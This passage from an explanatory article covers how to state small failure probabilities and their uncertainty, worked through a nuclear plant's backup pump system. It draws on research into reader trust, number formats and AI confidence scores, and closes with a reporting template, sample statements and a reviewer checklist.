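In this scheme, 56 in a million falls in the band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The figure that allows for an unsound analysis, 160 in a million, falls in the next band up. The aid's one in a million is exactly on a boundary. But the bands apply to a whole assessment period, such as a year, not to a single demand, so with two demands a year, 56 in a million becomes 112 in a million, which is in the higher band. A single band also does not show how uncertain the pump estimate is, because its 90% range touches three of them.

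Some of the everyday examples for the bands are in the wrong place. Four of a kind in poker, which has a chance of 1 in 4,165, illustrates the band from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, while a straight flush, at about 1 in 70,000, illustrates the band above. The scale also has no level for probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. These errors are easy to fix, and the written record of assumptions is the more valuable part of the framework. An engineer could attach the same record to a mean and a range.

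**Likelihood words** work only if somebody has defined them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a probability of 66 to 100%, and it can add a confidence rating based on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0 to 1%. That range includes every figure for the pump system, from the aid's one in a million to the 6,000 in a million that the tests allow, so the term would be accurate but wouldn't help the reader tell those figures apart. A confidence rating is still worth including if it comes with a reason, as in "low confidence, because nobody has counted how often both pumps failed together".

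### What ranges and hedges do to readers

Experts often worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, some saw the number with a range, and some saw the number with a sentence saying that it was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the number was 4.5 out of 7 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. Across four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal statement by 0.55. The verbal statement also slightly reduced trust in the source, while the range had no clear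 effect on it.

Small differences in format affected readers' trust. Writing "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not significantly reduce trust compared with giving the number alone. Leaving out the central figure, or replacing the range with "±99,000", did significantly reduce it. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect, because readers didn't notice that it expressed uncertainty.

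Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same with 10,519 people in 12 countries. They used an estimate that 17% of people in their seventies with COVID-19 need hospital care, with a range of 10 to 34%. Giving the range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source, while simply stating that the number was uncertain could lower both. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, a range also did little harm when the figure was a forecast of deaths. That is closer to the pump example, because a failure probability is also about the future. However, Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a range around a forecast of COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists.

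So an engineer who gives a central figure with a range is unlikely to lose much trust, but readers may not grasp how wide the range is. In the 2020 experiments, halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. If that holds for the pumps, many readers will see "1.9 to 200" and notice only that there is a range. It probably helps to say in words that the true figure could be almost four times higher than the estimate or 30 times lower. None of these experiments used a tiny probability, and all of them tested the general public, so their results are only a rough guide to what a plant owner would do.

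### "1 in N" and very small percentages

The same probability can look larger or smaller depending on how the writer expresses it. *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* reports seven experiments in which people found "1 in 200" bigger and more alarming than "5 in 1000". Pighin et al. (2023) describe the same pattern with rarer events, where an infection rate of "1 in 3811" put off potential tourists more than "26 out of 100,000". The effect also occurs with good outcomes. More people wanted a lottery ticket with a "1 in 27" chance than one with a "3.7%" chance. Replications have been mixed, but the pooled effect is small to medium. One reason for the effect may be that a single case is easier to picture, as Savadori and Pighin (2025) found in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*.

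Decimals seem to lower people's sense of risk instead. *Frequency or total number?* (Jie, 2022) compared ways of reporting COVID-19 cases and found that a proportion such as 0.0001 gave people the lowest sense of risk. In the original experiments on the "1 in X" effect, a picture with one icon per person removed the effect, but a picture for the pumps would need a million icons.

For the pumps, the best choice is probably "in a million" throughout, because a shared denominator lets the reader see at once that 160 is about three times 56. With "1 in 6,250" and "1 in 17,900", the reader has to divide, and the larger number belongs to the smaller risk. A single "1 in 18,000" in brackets may help readers who want to picture the risk.

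Readers can also mistake what a tiny probability describes. In a British rape case reviewed on appeal in 1994, an expert witness agreed that the chance of the attacker being anyone but the accused was one in 3 million. A figure like that from DNA evidence is normally the chance that a randomly chosen man would match. If several million men could have committed the crime, we would expect one or two innocent men to match as well. An owner who reads "one in a million" as the chance that the engineer is wrong about the pumps makes a similar mistake. The only remedy is to name the event in the same sentence as the number.

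### How people react to an AI system's confidence

The owner may also see the AI aid's answer directly, perhaps with a confidence score beside it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 5,151 American AI users each saw one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the versions were wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave five times the correct starting dose. Some people also saw a confidence label, some a percentage (85% or 30%) and some sources, while the rest saw only the answer.

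Expressing high rather than low confidence raised an answer's perceived accuracy only slightly, from 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5. Right answers scored 3.8 and wrong ones 3.6, so people could hardly tell them apart. People initially trusted answers with percentages less than answers in any other format. Once they learned whether an answer was right, the format no longer affected their trust, but they lost more trust in a wrong answer if it had expressed high confidence.

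Interviews with eight users suggest one reason the scores had so little effect. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and one thought high confidence meant the AI system had already checked its work. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. An aid that answers "0.0001% (confidence: 95%)" is therefore likely to be misread, because readers disagree about what the 95% means and could also mistake it for a 95% range around the failure probability.

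More detailed uncertainty scores can lead people to agree with a model more or check its answers less. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, an older model that got half of the questions wrong. Colouring each word by its uncertainty made people agree with the model more often. Scoring each step of the reasoning made them do fewer web searches and follow fewer links. A single score for the whole answer had neither effect, though it lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the formats reliably improved accuracy. The study had only about 48 people in each group and no specialists, so the details may not hold for engineers. But a confidence score on every gate of a fault tree could plausibly lead an engineer to study the scores instead of inspecting the equipment.

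Villavicencio and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while "There is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. For the pumps, it would be better still to tell the engineer what to check, for example, "I assumed separate power supplies; please confirm this on the electrical drawings." This also fits how people already check answers. In a survey of 1,000 users by Warren and colleagues, looking things up and reading the AI system's sources were among the most common methods, and asking the system for a confidence rating was among the least common.

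### When to leave the number out

Some specialists would rather not calculate a probability when the evidence is this thin. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) argues that PRA is impractical for new systems built on language models, especially against attackers who adapt, because it needs a list of everything that can go wrong and an estimate for each item. The paper instead catalogues more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine and other fields that work without probabilities. They include safety margins and layered defences, which nuclear plants already use, and fail-safe design, which would make the plant go to a safe state by itself if the water did not arrive.

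Robust decision making, a method from the literature on deep uncertainty, is a more systematic version of the same idea. The analyst tests each option under many models, without weighting them, and looks for one that does acceptably well in nearly all of them. Retiring the old backup stays below NRC's first limit under only some of the models already tested, while keeping it is acceptable under all of them.

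The analyst then tries to improve the weaker option. Suppose the owner retires the old backup but adds a third pump of a different make, with its own power supply. It has the same average failure rate as the other pumps, and its failures are unrelated to theirs. If the plant needs two working pumps, the system now fails on about 58 demands in a million instead of 2,000, assuming a 5% share of common causes. If one pump is enough, the system fails far less often, because all three have to fail. The owner no longer needs to know how many pumps the reactor requires, unless the share of common causes is close to 10%.

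There are good reasons to give a rough number anyway. Readers who aren't given one will supply their own, often zero. Safeguards also cost money, and readers can't tell from a list of 100 strategies which to buy or when to stop. Gutfraind and Bier concede that overlapping safety systems can add complexity and even new ways to fail, as happened at Three Mile Island, and that probabilities may lead to cheaper protection once there are more data. A rough number can be enough to settle a question. At 56 in a million, a $10 billion failure means an expected loss of $560,000 per demand. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the expected loss is still more than five times what the aid's figure implies. The calculation also showed that shared faults cause most of the risk, so a separate power supply is a better purchase than two slightly more reliable pumps.

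The best objection is that people repeat numbers without their caveats. Before the Iraq war, British intelligence assessments included warnings about the limits of the evidence, and an official inquiry later found that the public dossier had not made those warnings clear enough. Someone copying "56 in a million" from an engineer's report onto a slide could drop its caveats just as easily.

On balance, the engineer should give a number for whatever the records and the fault tree can support, and put the range in the same sentence so that the range is harder to leave out. When the answer depends almost entirely on a guess, as it does for the two-pump requirement, the separate results also need a safeguard.

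### A template, filled in for the pumps

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and unit | Neither backup pump delivers water when the start signal arrives, per demand, with both pumps in service |
| Best estimate | 56 in a million (about 1 in 18,000), if one pump is enough and 5% of pump failures have a shared cause |
| Range from inputs | 1.9 to 200 in a million (90% range), from uncertainty about the pumps' failure rate |
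| Results under other models | 17 in a million with a 1% share of common causes and 110 with 10%; about 2,000 if the plant needs both pumps |
| Allowance for error | About 160 in a million, with a 1% chance that the analysis is unsound and failure on 1% of demands in that case |
| What testing alone supports | Below 6,000 in a million (0.6%) with 95% confidence, from 500 tests without a failure |
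| What is left out | The shared valve (about 10 in a million more), the start signal, the water supply, floods, earthquakes, and pumps that start and then stop |
| What would change the figure | A count of failures that stopped both pumps, a calculation of how much water the reactor needs, or any failure in a full system test |

The allowance for error assumes that a competent person has compared the tree with the plant. If an AI aid produced the tree and nobody has checked it, the entry should be about 1,100 in a million.

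The last row makes it possible to refute the estimate. If 56 in a million is right, there is only about a 3% chance of seeing any failure in the next 500 tests. If one occurs, the engineer should therefore re-examine the fault tree rather than just add the failure to the records and carry on.

### Three versions of the statement

A bad version is short and looks precise:

> The backup cooling system is 99.9999% reliable (AI confidence: 95%).

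The reader can't tell whether the probability is per demand or per year, what counts as a failure, or what the 95% refers to. The 99.9999% is just the aid's one in a million restated.

An over-hedged version avoids being wrong by avoiding the question:

> The backup cooling system is very unlikely to fail, but this estimate has considerable uncertainty, and the system could be more or less reliable than estimated. We suggest consulting a qualified professional before making any decision.

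The owner is already consulting a qualified professional. Nothing here would help the owner decide whether to retire the old backup, and this kind of vague warning lowered trust in both the number and its source.

A good version takes longer to read, but the first two sentences can stand alone:

> We expect both backup pumps to fail on about 56 demands in a million (90% range: 2 to 200), or about 160 if we allow for a 1% chance of a serious mistake in our analysis. The estimate assumes that one pump can cool the reactor and that 5% of pump failures have a cause that stops both. If that share is 1%, the figure is 17 in a million, and if it is 10%, the figure is 110. If the reactor needs both pumps, the figure is about 2,000, and nobody has yet done the cooling calculation that would settle whether it does. The system has passed all 500 tests, but from those alone we can conclude only that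 it fails on fewer than 6,000 demands in a million. We have not included the shared valve (about 10 in a million more), the start signal, the water supply, floods, earthquakes, or pumps that stop after starting. Our estimate replaces the AI aid's earlier figure of 1 in a million, which ignored the shared power supply. We recommend keeping the old backup for now. Retiring it would add about 0.6 core damage accidents per million reactor-years on our best estimate, but 1.6 with the allowance for mistakes, and NRC's first limit is 1. We will reconsider after the cooling calculation and a review of past failures that stopped both pumps.

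The figure of 160 belongs near the top because an owner who saw only the 56 would conclude that the proposal was below the limit. The statement also needs to withdraw the old figure explicitly, since people who have already seen "one in a million" may otherwise keep using it.

### A checklist for the reviewer

- Find the event, the unit and the conditions. If the statement gives a rate per demand, convert it to a yearly rate before comparing it with a yearly limit.
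- Trace each input to a record that you can open. Treat a number with no source as a guess, however many digits it has.
- Compare the estimate with what testing alone supports. If it is thousands of times smaller, identify the assumption that makes up the difference.
- Look for anything the parts have in common, such as power, valves, maintenance crews, software or weather.
- Ask what the range covers. A range from the inputs alone does not include a wrong fault tree.
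- Check whether any credible alternative model puts the result on the other side of the limit.
- Ask who looked for mistakes, and whether that person or system would be likely to make the same ones.
- Read the first sentence by itself, as it would appear on a slide, and decide whether it would mislead someone.
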